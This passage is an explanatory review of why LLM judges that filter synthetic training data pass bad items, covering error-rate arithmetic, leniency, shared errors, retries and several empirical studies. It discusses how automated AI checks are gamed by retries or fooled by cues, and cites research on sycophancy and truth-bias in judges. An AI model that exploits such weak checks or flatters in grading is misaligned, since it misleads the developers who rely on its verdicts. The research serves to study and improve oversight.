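# Why LLM judges approve low-quality synthetic data, and how to detect it

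## How per-document grading works and what rubber-stamping means

Synthetic data is text that a large language model (LLM) writes to train or test other models. Developers use it partly because human writing is running short. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, cites a projection that model training will have used up the public stock of human text by about 2028. A model can write hundreds of thousands of exam questions, dialogues or pieces of legal advice, but it also produces many invented facts and near-duplicates. Nobody has time to read all of it, so developers commonly have a language model check it. An LLM judge, or grader, is a language model prompted to score a text, or to pass or reject it. Such judges often pass nearly everything. That may mean that the data are good or that the judge cannot tell good from bad, and the size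 of the finished dataset does not show which.

### From seed to retained set

Van Duijn and colleagues describe synthetic data production as a loop. A generator model writes a large pool of raw text from a small seed set, a curation stage filters and scores the pool, and the remaining text trains a model, which may serve as the generator in the next round. Curation includes judge scoring as well as mechanical steps such as removing duplicates and checking formats. Amiruddin writes in *Benchmarking and Standardization of Evaluation Protocols* that most evaluation pipelines use the judge this way, as a scorer or a one-shot filter.

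*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind, built to teach German law to two small open models. The seeds were sections of German statutes, including the Civil Code (BGB). For each section, a generator was told to write question-and-answer pairs that relied only on the statute text and cited it. The prompts had four difficulty levels. Under BGB § 857, for example, a dead person's possession passes to the heir. The Level 1 prompt turned this section into a plain question about what happens to possession when someone dies. The Level 3 prompt produced a short case in which an acquaintance clears valuables out of a dead tenant's flat before the heir can get there.

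The pairs then went to a reviewer model with its own prompt, which contained the clause, up to five pairs written from it, and a rubric (a written list of criteria). The reviewer was supposed to answer "Yes" if the clause explicitly answered the question and fully supported the answer, and "No" if the answer added anything beyond the clause, the question was vague, or the pair repeated another one in the batch. It returned a verdict and a one-sentence reason for each pair, and the pipeline discarded every "No".

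| Level | Candidates | Retained | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what the provision states | 12,048 | 9,993 | 82.9% |
| 2: the same, in a client's words | 12,194 | 8,986 | 73.7% |
| 3: a short case | 7,094 | 4,485 | 63.2% |
| 4: a case needing several sections | 441 | 441 | 100% |
| All | 31,777 | 23,905 | 75.2% |

Bashir and colleagues write that rejections concentrate in Levels 1 and 2, which account for 5,263 of the 7,872. But the rejection rate was highest at Level 3, where more than a third of the pairs failed, and no pairs failed at Level 4, the hardest. They interpret this pattern as a sign that the reviewer removes noise and keeps the rare multi-section questions. They may be right, since the generator had instructions to write nothing when the sections supported no valid case. But the reviewer may equally have been unable to find the faults in harder answers. The counts fit both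 explanations, and Bashir and colleagues report no human check of the verdicts.

The training results do not settle the question either. On open questions about the BGB, the larger model scored 76.4% after training on the filtered set and 46.6% after training on a simpler, unfiltered one. But the two sets came from different prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reviewer.

Other pipelines ask the judge to score each item and keep those that reach a threshold. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a small judge model with a five-point scale and keeps pairs that score 4 or more. *UniToolCall* (2026), which generates examples of models using software tools, is stricter. For most items, it requires an average of at least 8 across six metrics and no single metric below 4. A failed item goes back to the generator for up to three more attempts, which also gives a weak generator several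 chances to get past the same judge. The toolkit *CuratorKIT* (2026) can turn a PDF into question-and-answer pairs and filter them at a threshold of 0.7 with about ten lines of code.

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes point-wise judging, where the judge gets one candidate, from pair-wise and list-wise judging, where it compares several. Per-document grading is point-wise judging applied to a dataset. The judge gets a document and a rubric, and sometimes the source. It doesn't see the rest of the dataset, so it cannot detect set-level properties, such as a missing topic or the same question recurring under hundreds of statutes. The German reviewer is a slight exception, because it could catch repetition within its batch of five. A per-document judge also has no text to compare the document with, such as a held-out reference, which is real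 or expert-written text that developers keep away from the generator.

### Error rates, accuracy and the pass rate

Testing a judge requires documents of known quality. Either human experts label the documents, or someone deliberately adds a fault to a document, called a planted defect, and checks whether the judge catches it. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good documents it passes, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad documents it rejects. A bad document that the judge approves is called a false pass.

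*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured a TPR of roughly 96% and a TNR of roughly 25% in LLM judges of programming feedback. Given 1,000 documents, of which 200 are bad, a judge with these rates would pass 768 of the 800 good documents and 150 of the 200 bad ones. That would leave 918 documents and reduce the bad share only from 20% to 16.3%. If the TNR were 90%, just 20 bad documents would pass, leaving 788 documents with a bad share of 2.5%.

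| Judge | Good passed | Bad passed | Retained | Bad share | Accuracy | TPR + TNR − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| TPR 96%, TNR 25% | 768 | 150 | 918 | 16.3% | 81.8% | 0.21 |
| TPR 96%, TNR 90% | 768 | 20 | 788 | 2.5% | 94.8% | 0.86 |

The arithmetic is simplest in odds. Filtering multiplies the ratio of bad to good documents by a fixed factor:

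(bad ÷ good) after = (bad ÷ good) before × (1 − TNR) ÷ TPR

The factor is 0.75 ÷ 0.96, or 0.78, for the weak judge and about 0.10 for the strong one. A judge that passes good and bad documents at the same rate has a factor of 1, so it shrinks the dataset without changing the proportion of bad documents.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides much of this. The weak judge gets 81.8% of its verdicts right, only slightly more than the 80% it would get by approving everything. Accuracy becomes more misleading as bad documents get rarer. If only 75 of the 1,000 documents were bad, roughly the share in Jain and colleagues' data, the weak judge would be right about 907 times, while a judge that approved everything would be right 925 times.

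Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend judging the judges by Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = TPR + TNR − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for random guessing, and it does not depend on the share of bad documents in the test set. In one of their cases, 8.3% of the items were safety violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless items, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher accuracy, at 90% against 85%, but A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49. J gives both kinds of error equal weight, which a developer with plenty of spare candidates may not want. That developer would still choose A here, because it leaves fewer violations among the items it clears.

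The pass rate on its own is even less informative than accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected value, which in the terms used here is

pass rate = TPR × good share + (1 − TNR) × bad share

This is one equation with three unknowns: the two rates and the share of good documents. The 91.8% pass rate of the weak judge could just as well come from a perfect judge reading a set with 82 bad documents, or from a program that approves 91.8% of documents at random. Lee and colleagues show that someone who knows the two rates, usually from a sample with human labels, can solve for the good share:

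good share = (pass rate + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the weak judge, that is 0.168 ÷ 0.21, which gives the correct 80%. The correction shows how many documents are good but not which ones. As J approaches zero, so does the denominator, and even the count becomes impossible to recover.

A high pass rate can go with mostly sound data. The filter used on the training data for *Dual Optimal* (2026) removed only 8.8% of instances, and a human auditor who sampled the accepted ones found each of three types of defect in 2.4% to 4.9% of them. The audit doesn't show whether the filter is the reason the data is mostly sound, because a TNR can't be calculated from accepted items alone.

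The audit in *VisionFoundry* (2026), a project on synthetic images, checked rejected items as well as accepted ones. The filter passed 100 of 140 candidates (71.4%), and 99 of those were valid. It rejected 30 of the 31 faulty candidates. The pass rate is close to the German reviewer's 75.2%, but only the image project has evidence of whether its pass rate reflects accurate grading.

### Leniency and rubber-stamping

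Suppose a judge scores the 1,000 documents from 1 to 10, giving the bad ones 6 or 7 and the good ones 8 or 9, and the pass mark is 6. Every document passes, so J is zero at that mark. Raising the mark to 8 removes all 200 bad documents and no good ones. This judge is lenient, meaning its pass mark is too low but it ranks every good document above every bad one.

Another judge gives a 7 to nearly every document, good or bad. Almost everything passes with a pass mark of 7 and almost nothing with a pass mark of 8, but about 20% of the documents that pass are bad either way. This judge is rubber-stamping, because it passes good and bad documents at nearly the same rate and its J stays near zero at every pass mark. The weak judge in the worked example, with a J of 0.21, comes close to rubber-stamping. A judge that returns only "Yes" or "No" has no pass mark to adjust, so if its J is near zero,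 the developer has to change the prompt, the input or the model.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human observers, distinguishes sensitivity, which is how far apart good and bad items look to the observer, from the criterion, which is where the observer draws the line. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies both concepts to LLM judges and shows that the criterion can become stricter without a change in sensitivity. As the researchers added more detailed accounts of how an answer had supposedly been checked, the share of correct answers that one judge rejected rose from 58% to 96%, while the five judges together still caught nearly every planted error.

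*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a judge that is lenient but still distinguishes good answers from weak ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, checked constructed science answers against ten-point checklists. It credited 10.4% of the points that were absent and missed 0.1% of those that were present, so almost all its errors favoured approval. Yet its total scores correlated at 0.921 with the true ones. A somewhat higher pass mark would offset most of the leniency.

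Recalibration does the same job more systematically. It uses a small human-labeled sample to map the judge's scores onto the human scale. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tried 17 such methods on four judges and five datasets, and 14 of them brought the scores significantly closer to human ratings. The median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494. Most of the standard methods never map a higher score below a lower one, so they cannot reorder documents. Recalibration can therefore correct leniency, but it cannot help a judge whose scores carry no information.

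Both conditions occur in ordinary model updates. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Between versions 3.5 and 3.6, the Qwen judge became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations but also better at separating clean proposals from flawed ones. A developer could keep this judge and adjust the pass mark. The Mistral-Small judge also gave higher average scores after its update from 3.1 to 3.2, but it became worse at separating the two groups, and the gap between their scores shrank from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, with a rationale tailored to each.

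The same Mistral version still distinguished good work from bad when reviewing code, and rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its proposal scores. Rubber-stamping therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and task, so a judge's good record on one task is only weak evidence that it will grade another well.

### Ambient cues

A verdict that does not follow quality may follow an ambient cue, which is a feature of a text or its surroundings that suggests quality without being the quality under test. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels that attributed an answer to an expert or a human, or gave it a recent date, shifted verdicts, but the judges' written justifications never mentioned the labels. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that rich formatting and fake references sway both LLM and human judges. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026),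 claims that somebody had already judged the item moved judges most when the supposed source was a domain expert.

Cues can bias a judge toward approval or rejection. In that last study, a claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a claim of success did on four of five datasets. But the most common cues in a synthetic dataset are probably favourable, because a single generator writes its good and bad documents with the same fluent sentences and tidy layout. A judge that responds mainly to those features will pass good and bad documents at nearly the same rate.

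## Theoretical reasons to expect false passes

A judge can approve bad documents even when fluency and layout don't influence it. It may lack the information needed to recognize that a document is bad, and it cannot detect repetition across the dataset. The pipeline may also give a bad document several chances to pass, and the judge may make the same mistakes as the generator. Each of these arguments rests on its own assumptions, and a pipeline can avoid one of these problems and still have another. The looser idea that training models to be agreeable makes them lenient judges has less evidence.

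### Missing information

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question. One of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, so human annotators had marked the answer as an error. A judge that read only the answer found no error in any of three runs. The same judge flagged the error when its prompt included the passages.

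If the passages had contained nothing about cost, the same answer would have been correct, and the judge would have read the same words. A judge that always gives those words the same verdict will be wrong in one of the two cases.

The general form of this limit is the data-processing inequality. Let Q be the quality of a document, X its text and V the verdict. If the verdict depends on quality only through the text, then

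I(Q; V) ≤ I(Q; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A better prompt or a larger model can bring the left side closer to the right side but never above it. The same limit applies to Youden's J. If f(x) is the chance that the judge passes text x, then

J = Σ f(x) × [p(x | good) − p(x | bad)]

J is largest when the judge passes exactly the texts that are more common among good documents than among bad ones. If half the bad documents have visible faults and the other half look just like good ones, no judge can have a J above 0.5. If all the bad documents look just like good ones, J is zero for every judge.

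The argument assumes that the judge has only the text. A real judge also has knowledge from its training, K, which raises the limit to I(Q; X, K). A model trained on the German Civil Code may detect a misquoted section even if the prompt doesn't include the original, but it cannot do the same for a private contract. Kumar and colleagues call this knowledge a partial and unreliable second channel. Without the source, the most expensive of the three judges they tested did little better than the cheapest. They add that three similar scores show a plateau but do not prove a limit.

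A judge that lacks the information it needs should be poor at separating good data from bad, but it won't necessarily be lenient. It falls back on a default, which may be rejection. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge that wasn't shown the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. Missing information leads to false passes only when the default is approval, for instance because the prompt allows rejection only for a demonstrable fault.

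If a judge without the source could reliably sort documents whose correctness depends on private facts, that would count against the argument. If giving a particular judge the source left J unchanged, even though the judge could use a source of that length, the argument would not explain that judge's false passes.

### Repetition across the dataset

Let p(x) be the share of documents of kind x in the pool, and f(x) the chance that the judge passes them. After filtering, their share is

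p′(x) = p(x) × f(x) ÷ overall pass rate

When a judge passes two kinds of document equally often, their relative frequencies don't change. Suppose 400 of 1,000 stories share one plot, but each story is acceptable on its own and the judge passes all 1,000. Stories with that plot still make up 40% of the dataset. If the judge instead rejects 120 of the other 600 stories for bad writing, the repeated plot's share rises to 45%. A topic that the generator never wrote about stays absent however good the judge is.

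Strictly, none of the 400 approvals is a false pass, because each story meets the rubric. A judge with a perfect J of 1 would also approve them all. Whether the stories as a set count as low quality depends partly on how quality is defined. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, lists redundancy, lack of diversity and imbalance among the defects of training data, but notes that researchers disagree on whether diversity is part of quality at all. Diversity does affect what a model learns. *SPARQ* (2025) filtered synthetic reasoning problems and found that selecting for quality alone helped more on test problems similar to the training data, while selecting for diversity alone helped more on dissimilar ones.

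Synthetic data can become highly repetitive without anyone intending it. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked a model for five exam questions, cleared the conversation and repeated this 200 times. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The figure for ideas about sustainable packaging was only about 4%, so the problem depends heavily on the subject. Each request began with a blank context, so the model couldn't see what it had already written. A judge that scores documents one at a time can't see the other documents either, so it can't detect this repetition.

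In *CuraWeb* (2026), a web-text pipeline, the topic mix barely changed through several stages of quality filtering and deduplication, as the formula predicts for a filter that passes all topics at similar rates. The entropy of the topic distribution, which measures how evenly documents spread over topics, stayed between 4.42 and 4.43 until a final stage deliberately resampled the topics. The developers count this stability as an advantage because the filters suppressed no subject, but such filters would also preserve a lopsided mix.

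The formula assumes that f depends only on the document. A judge with a record of everything it has accepted breaks this assumption, and even a judge without one may recognise a stock plot. Lingo and Chhajer exploit this by having the model estimate how likely another model would be to produce the same idea. Their pipeline drops any idea with an estimate above 10%, such as a "smart water bottle", which was estimated at 45%. If a repeated plot's share fell after ordinary per-document grading, that would show the judge already penalises plots the generator overuses.

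Small differences in f matter more when the filtered data trains the next generator. If each generator reproduced its training set exactly, the share of x after t rounds would be proportional to p(x) × f(x)^t. If two kinds of document started out equally common and had pass rates of 90% and 60%, the first would be about 58 times as common as the second after ten rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) reports this kind of collapse in small simulations that retrained only on selected samples. Adding real data to each round kept the process stable.

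Whether the repeated filtering improves quality depends on what the judge rewards. If q(x) is the quality of x, one round of filtering changes average quality by

Cov(q, f) ÷ overall pass rate

so quality rises only if better documents are more likely to pass. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) proves a similar condition for its own model of curation. For a rubber-stamping judge the covariance is close to zero, and any small preference it does have, such as one for tidy layout, still accumulates over the rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a biased verifier in linear regression and finds that filtering can help or harm in the short run, depending on the bias, the strictness of the filter and the amount of synthetic data.

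### Repeated tries and picking the best

Some pipelines send rejected documents back to the generator for another attempt. A judge with a TNR of 25% passes a bad document 75% of the time. If every attempt is bad and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − TNR^n. For three attempts, that is 1 − 0.25³, or 98.4%.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 seeds always lead to good documents and 200 always lead to bad ones, perhaps because the seed text supports no valid question. With a TPR of 96%, the bad share of the retained set grows with the number of attempts:

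| Attempts allowed | Bad share, TNR 25% | Bad share, TNR 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Three attempts almost eliminate the benefit of the weak judge. The benefit of the strong judge shrinks more slowly, but with unlimited attempts the strong judge would also end at 20%.

The damage comes from differences between seeds. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the case where every attempt has the same chance p of being good. If the pipeline draws N candidates and keeps one of the accepted ones at random, the chance of ending with a good document is

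(a ÷ s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

where a = TPR × p is the chance that an attempt is good and passes, and s = a + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p) is the chance that it passes at all. The first factor is the share of good documents among those that pass, and it does not depend on N. More attempts then fill more slots without making the mix worse. When seeds differ, the easy ones pass early, and the slots that remain open belong more and more to seeds for which the generator has nothing good to offer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same effect in programming tasks with human-written tests as the judge.

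*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu et al., 2026) checked this with human experts on mathematics problems. In a sample of answers that an automatic verifier had passed, the experts found 28% wrong when the problem had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three to four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two LLM judges put that last figure at only 24% and 13%. The error rate rises because correct answers are rarer on problems that need more attempts, so false passes make up more of the total. For example, if a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers, a problem whose answers pass 10% of the time produces no more passes than it would if every answer were wrong.

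The 98.4% is an upper limit for a judge that passes 75% of bad documents on average. If the judge always misses the faults from three quarters of the bad seeds and always catches the rest, retries change nothing and 75% still get through. The generator may also repair the fault between attempts, particularly if it receives the judge's reason for rejecting the document. The argument would no longer be convincing if human readers, not knowing how many attempts each document took, rated those accepted on the third attempt as good as those accepted on the first.

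Other pipelines generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. On average, the top scorer among 100 candidates is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and its score is too high by another 1.8. Selection still improves quality, but by only half as much as it raises the score.

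A few badly overrated documents can make selection harmful. Suppose 80% of candidates are good, but 0.5% of all candidates are good and score 10 out of 10, while 1% are bad and score 10. A random pick is good 80% of the time. The highest-scoring of 200 candidates has a score of 10 about 95% of the time, and two thirds of those winners are bad. Iyengar proves in general that as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the winner is good approaches the share of good candidates at the top of the scale.

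That share varies in practice. Iyengar reports that selecting the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, gave correct answers on 86–93% of problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by LLM judges. On the science benchmark GPQA, the same method reached only about 43%, worse than the 46–49% from a single judge call. Selecting by top score is therefore safe only where somebody has checked the quality of the top-scoring answers.

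### Shared origin

Generators and judges learn from similar text. If a false belief is common in that text, the generator may write it down and the judge may accept it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact rate at which this happens when two models assess the same false claims. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

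P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a generator and a judge each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family in one set-up, both accept 9.8%. The judge then accepts 49% of the false claims that the generator accepts, compared with 20% of false claims in general. The errors in a synthetic dataset are presumably in large part claims that the generator would also accept, so a judge can do well on planted defects from another source and much worse on the data it has to filter.

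The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different model family. In the same set-up, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' beliefs, that share rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues had both models assess fixed claims and note that errors may correlate more when one model judges the other's text.

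Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after controlling for company and size. When one model's answers were used as the answer key, weaker models got inflated scores because the key contained some of their mistakes.

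Question difficulty is probably not the main cause of this overlap. Hard questions could produce it without any shared training, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

Shared errors can make judges too strict rather than too lenient. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a different type of grading model. The LLMs repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors, and both kinds of judge gave lower grades than human raters. The study could not separate several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading of the rubric, and unstated conventions among the raters.

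One could test this argument by comparing equally accurate judges, some trained on data similar to the generator's and some on very different data. If both groups passed the generator's errors equally often, shared training data would not explain the false passes. Switching to a judge from a different model family helps only a little, which is evidence against the argument, but weak evidence, because different families may have learned from much the same web text.

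### Agreeableness

Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this increases sycophancy, or agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highly rated ones. This habit may carry over to grading, although a grading prompt often contains no opinion to agree with. Truth-bias, the tendency to take statements as honest by default, is a closer match for false passes. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from sycophancy and cites truth-bias rates of 67–99% in early models. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models have less of this bias but still recognise truth much better than deception. Neither finding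 shows that training for agreeableness causes truth-bias, since a model could also learn it from ordinary text, in which most statements are sincere.

Agreeableness should shift a judge's criterion toward approval and leave its sensitivity unchanged. With passing a good document as the hit, the standard formulas for sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) become

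d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A negative c means leniency. The weak judge, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, has a d′ of 1.08 and a c of −1.21. If its scores for good and bad documents have equal spread, as the formulas assume, a pass mark halfway between the two groups would raise its J from 0.21 to 0.41. Leniency could therefore account for a good part of its failure, although one pair of rates cannot confirm this.

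The most direct test compares a model before and after post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant. If agreeableness causes false passes, post-training should lower c and leave d′ unchanged. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) made this comparison for six open models, though not on quality grading. When the models judged whether a human or an AI had written German texts, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, even though simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations could still separate the texts well. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected the answers of several models that had done poorly. Post-training therefore changed how well the models used what they had encoded, for better or worse depending on the task. A general shift toward approval would not explain this.

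A model's preference for the word "yes" can look like generosity toward the text it is judging. When Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models whether claims were true, both models in a pair accepted 30% of the false ones. Adjusting for how often the models answered "yes" reduced this to about 13%. Asking whether a document has a fault, instead of whether it is good, would separate the two explanations, because a generous model would still approve the document, while a model that favours "yes" would reject too much.

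Testing the judge on text from other authors would help distinguish agreeableness from blind spots it shares with the generator. An agreeable judge should also be lenient toward text by humans and unrelated models, whereas a judge with shared blind spots should mainly pass errors it would make itself. Giving the judge the source material tests whether it lacks information, because a judge with only that problem should then separate good samples from bad ones much better.

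Researchers could also vary agreeableness directly with personas. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models. But in most of the models, adopting a persona reduced sycophancy compared with no persona, so the experiment should compare agreeable personas with disagreeable ones.

The shift toward rejection that Chen and colleagues found is evidence against a general tendency to approve. However, they told the judges in the prompt that the assistant was sometimes wrong, which may have outweighed any tendency to agree.

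## Experiments in which the bad items are known

Theory gives reasons to expect false passes but no estimate of how common they are. In studies where human labels or a program identify the bad items, the share that judges correctly reject (the TNR) ranges from below 25% to almost 100%. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the judge had a correct answer to compare with.

### Feedback on student programs

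Jain and colleagues used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Six generator models received the assignment, the student's code and the test cases, and returned a corrected program with comments on particular lines. Human experts marked every comment as valid or invalid. The labels for GPT-4's comments came from an earlier dataset, and labelling the other five generators' comments took about 200 hours. Of the 5,973 comments, 453 (7.6%) were invalid: 362 made a wrong suggestion, and 91 referred to code that did not exist in the student's program.

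Fourteen models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then served as validators. Their prompt included the test results, a warning that comments might be invalid, and instructions to list the student's mistakes and analyse each comment before classifying it. Most validators still had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%.

Two features of the prompt may have favoured approval. The validator had to compare the student's code with a corrected program, but the same generator produced both that program and the comments, so a wrong comment could come with a wrong correction that agreed with it. The prompt also contained one worked example, and the comment spelled out in it was valid.

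A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would remove 113 of the 453 invalid comments, along with about 220 valid ones. The invalid share would fall only from 7.6% to 6.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, but also the lowest TPR, 83.8%. It would remove 242 invalid comments and about 890 valid ones, leaving an invalid share of 4.4%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than the other validators, but it may not have been better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. Its d′, which measures that ability, is 1.07, almost the same as for a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. Its criterion c is −0.45, compared with −1.21 for that judge, and a lower c means more leniency. The 96% and 25% are round figures for a group of models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the typical validator differed from Gemini mainly in being more lenient.

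Leniency does not fully explain the missed comments, because the validators tended to miss the same ones. Only 2% of the invalid comments were caught by all 14 validators, and 26% or 29% were missed by all 14 (the paper gives both figures). If each validator had independently missed 75% of the invalid comments, fewer than 2% would have been missed by all 14. This fits the argument about shared errors, though some comments may be harder to check than others. Labelling mistakes could also contribute. If the experts had wrongly marked 2% of the valid comments as invalid, those comments, about 110 of them, would make up nearly a quarter of the invalid set, and the validators would have been right to approve them.

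Individual validators' estimates of the share of valid comments from one generator, Qwen Coder Plus, also ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, while the experts put it at 92.8%. A high rank in public preference votes did not guarantee a good TNR for a validator. Jain and colleagues reduce these errors with a minority veto and a regression correction.

Jain and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found this asymmetry. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reported the same bias toward approval, and a 2024 study by Kamoi and colleagues found that strong models missed most of the errors in other models' answers.

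### Code and free text without a reference answer

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, used test suites instead of human labels to determine which functions were correct. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and some by the models themselves. The judges saw a task description and the candidate function, but no correct implementation. Crupi and colleagues first had to clean the benchmark because some test suites were unreliable. For 26 of the Java problems, a function that did nothing or returned a fixed value passed all the tests.

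| Judge | Items | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | Java functions | 82% | 21% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Java functions | 72% | 50% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python functions | 46% | 65% | 0.11 |
| Typical validator, Jain and colleagues | Comments on student code | 96% | 25% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Jain and colleagues | Comments on student code | 83.8% | 53.5% | 0.37 |

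DeepSeek Coder 1.3B came very close to pure rubber-stamping, passing 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the wrong ones. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, but it passed half of the wrong Java functions and rejected more than half of the correct Python functions. A judge that discriminates poorly can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient. Some judges wrongly rejected code for being slow, although the prompt asked only whether it was correct.

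In many pipelines, the judge gives a score instead of a verdict. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) tested 12 open models as judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The judges rated every answer on its own, without a reference answer. Preferred answers often averaged above 8 out of 10, but some judges, including Qwen2.5 70B, also gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

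The ratings were also unstable. When judges rated the same answer ten times with some randomness in their output, the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent gave theirs 40–50% of the time.

With scores this close together, ties are frequent. Girrbach and colleagues report how often the preferred answer scored strictly higher and how often it scored at least as high, so the share of ties follows by subtraction:

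| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Changing to the ten-point scale reduced ties for both judges. For Llama, the share of pairs in the right order rose by 11 percentage points and the share in the wrong order by 4, so the five-point scale had obscured real differences between answers. For InternLM, the two shares rose by 17 and 18 points, about what random ordering of the tied pairs would produce. A finer scale can therefore help if a judge's scores are merely compressed, but it only adds noise if the judge can't distinguish between the answers.

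Some of the information that compression hides can be recovered from the model's probabilities for each possible answer. Girrbach and colleagues replaced the single rating with an average of all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. This method and a similar one based on the probability of "yes" raised average accuracy in comparisons by up to 5 points.

These results are clearer evidence of score compression than of false passes. The preferences came from GPT-4, not from people, and a rejected answer may be good and only slightly worse than the preferred one, so an average score of 7 or 8 could be fair.

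In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared LLM judges with crowdworkers at finding low-quality texts among model outputs. Both groups found it difficult, but the models did better overall. Panels of frontier models agreed with developers' careful judgments of low quality more closely than panels of cheaper models did. Replacing a weak judge with crowdworkers may therefore not help much, and crowd labels are a questionable standard for testing LLM judges.

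### Judges that passed few bad items

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that made no false passes in its tests. The pipeline generates software tools, such as a calculator for option prices, and has a language model simulate their responses. The judge receives the tool's written specification, a request and the simulated response, and decides whether the response is correct. In one case, the judge caught the simulator returning data instead of an error message for a request whose start date was later than its end date.

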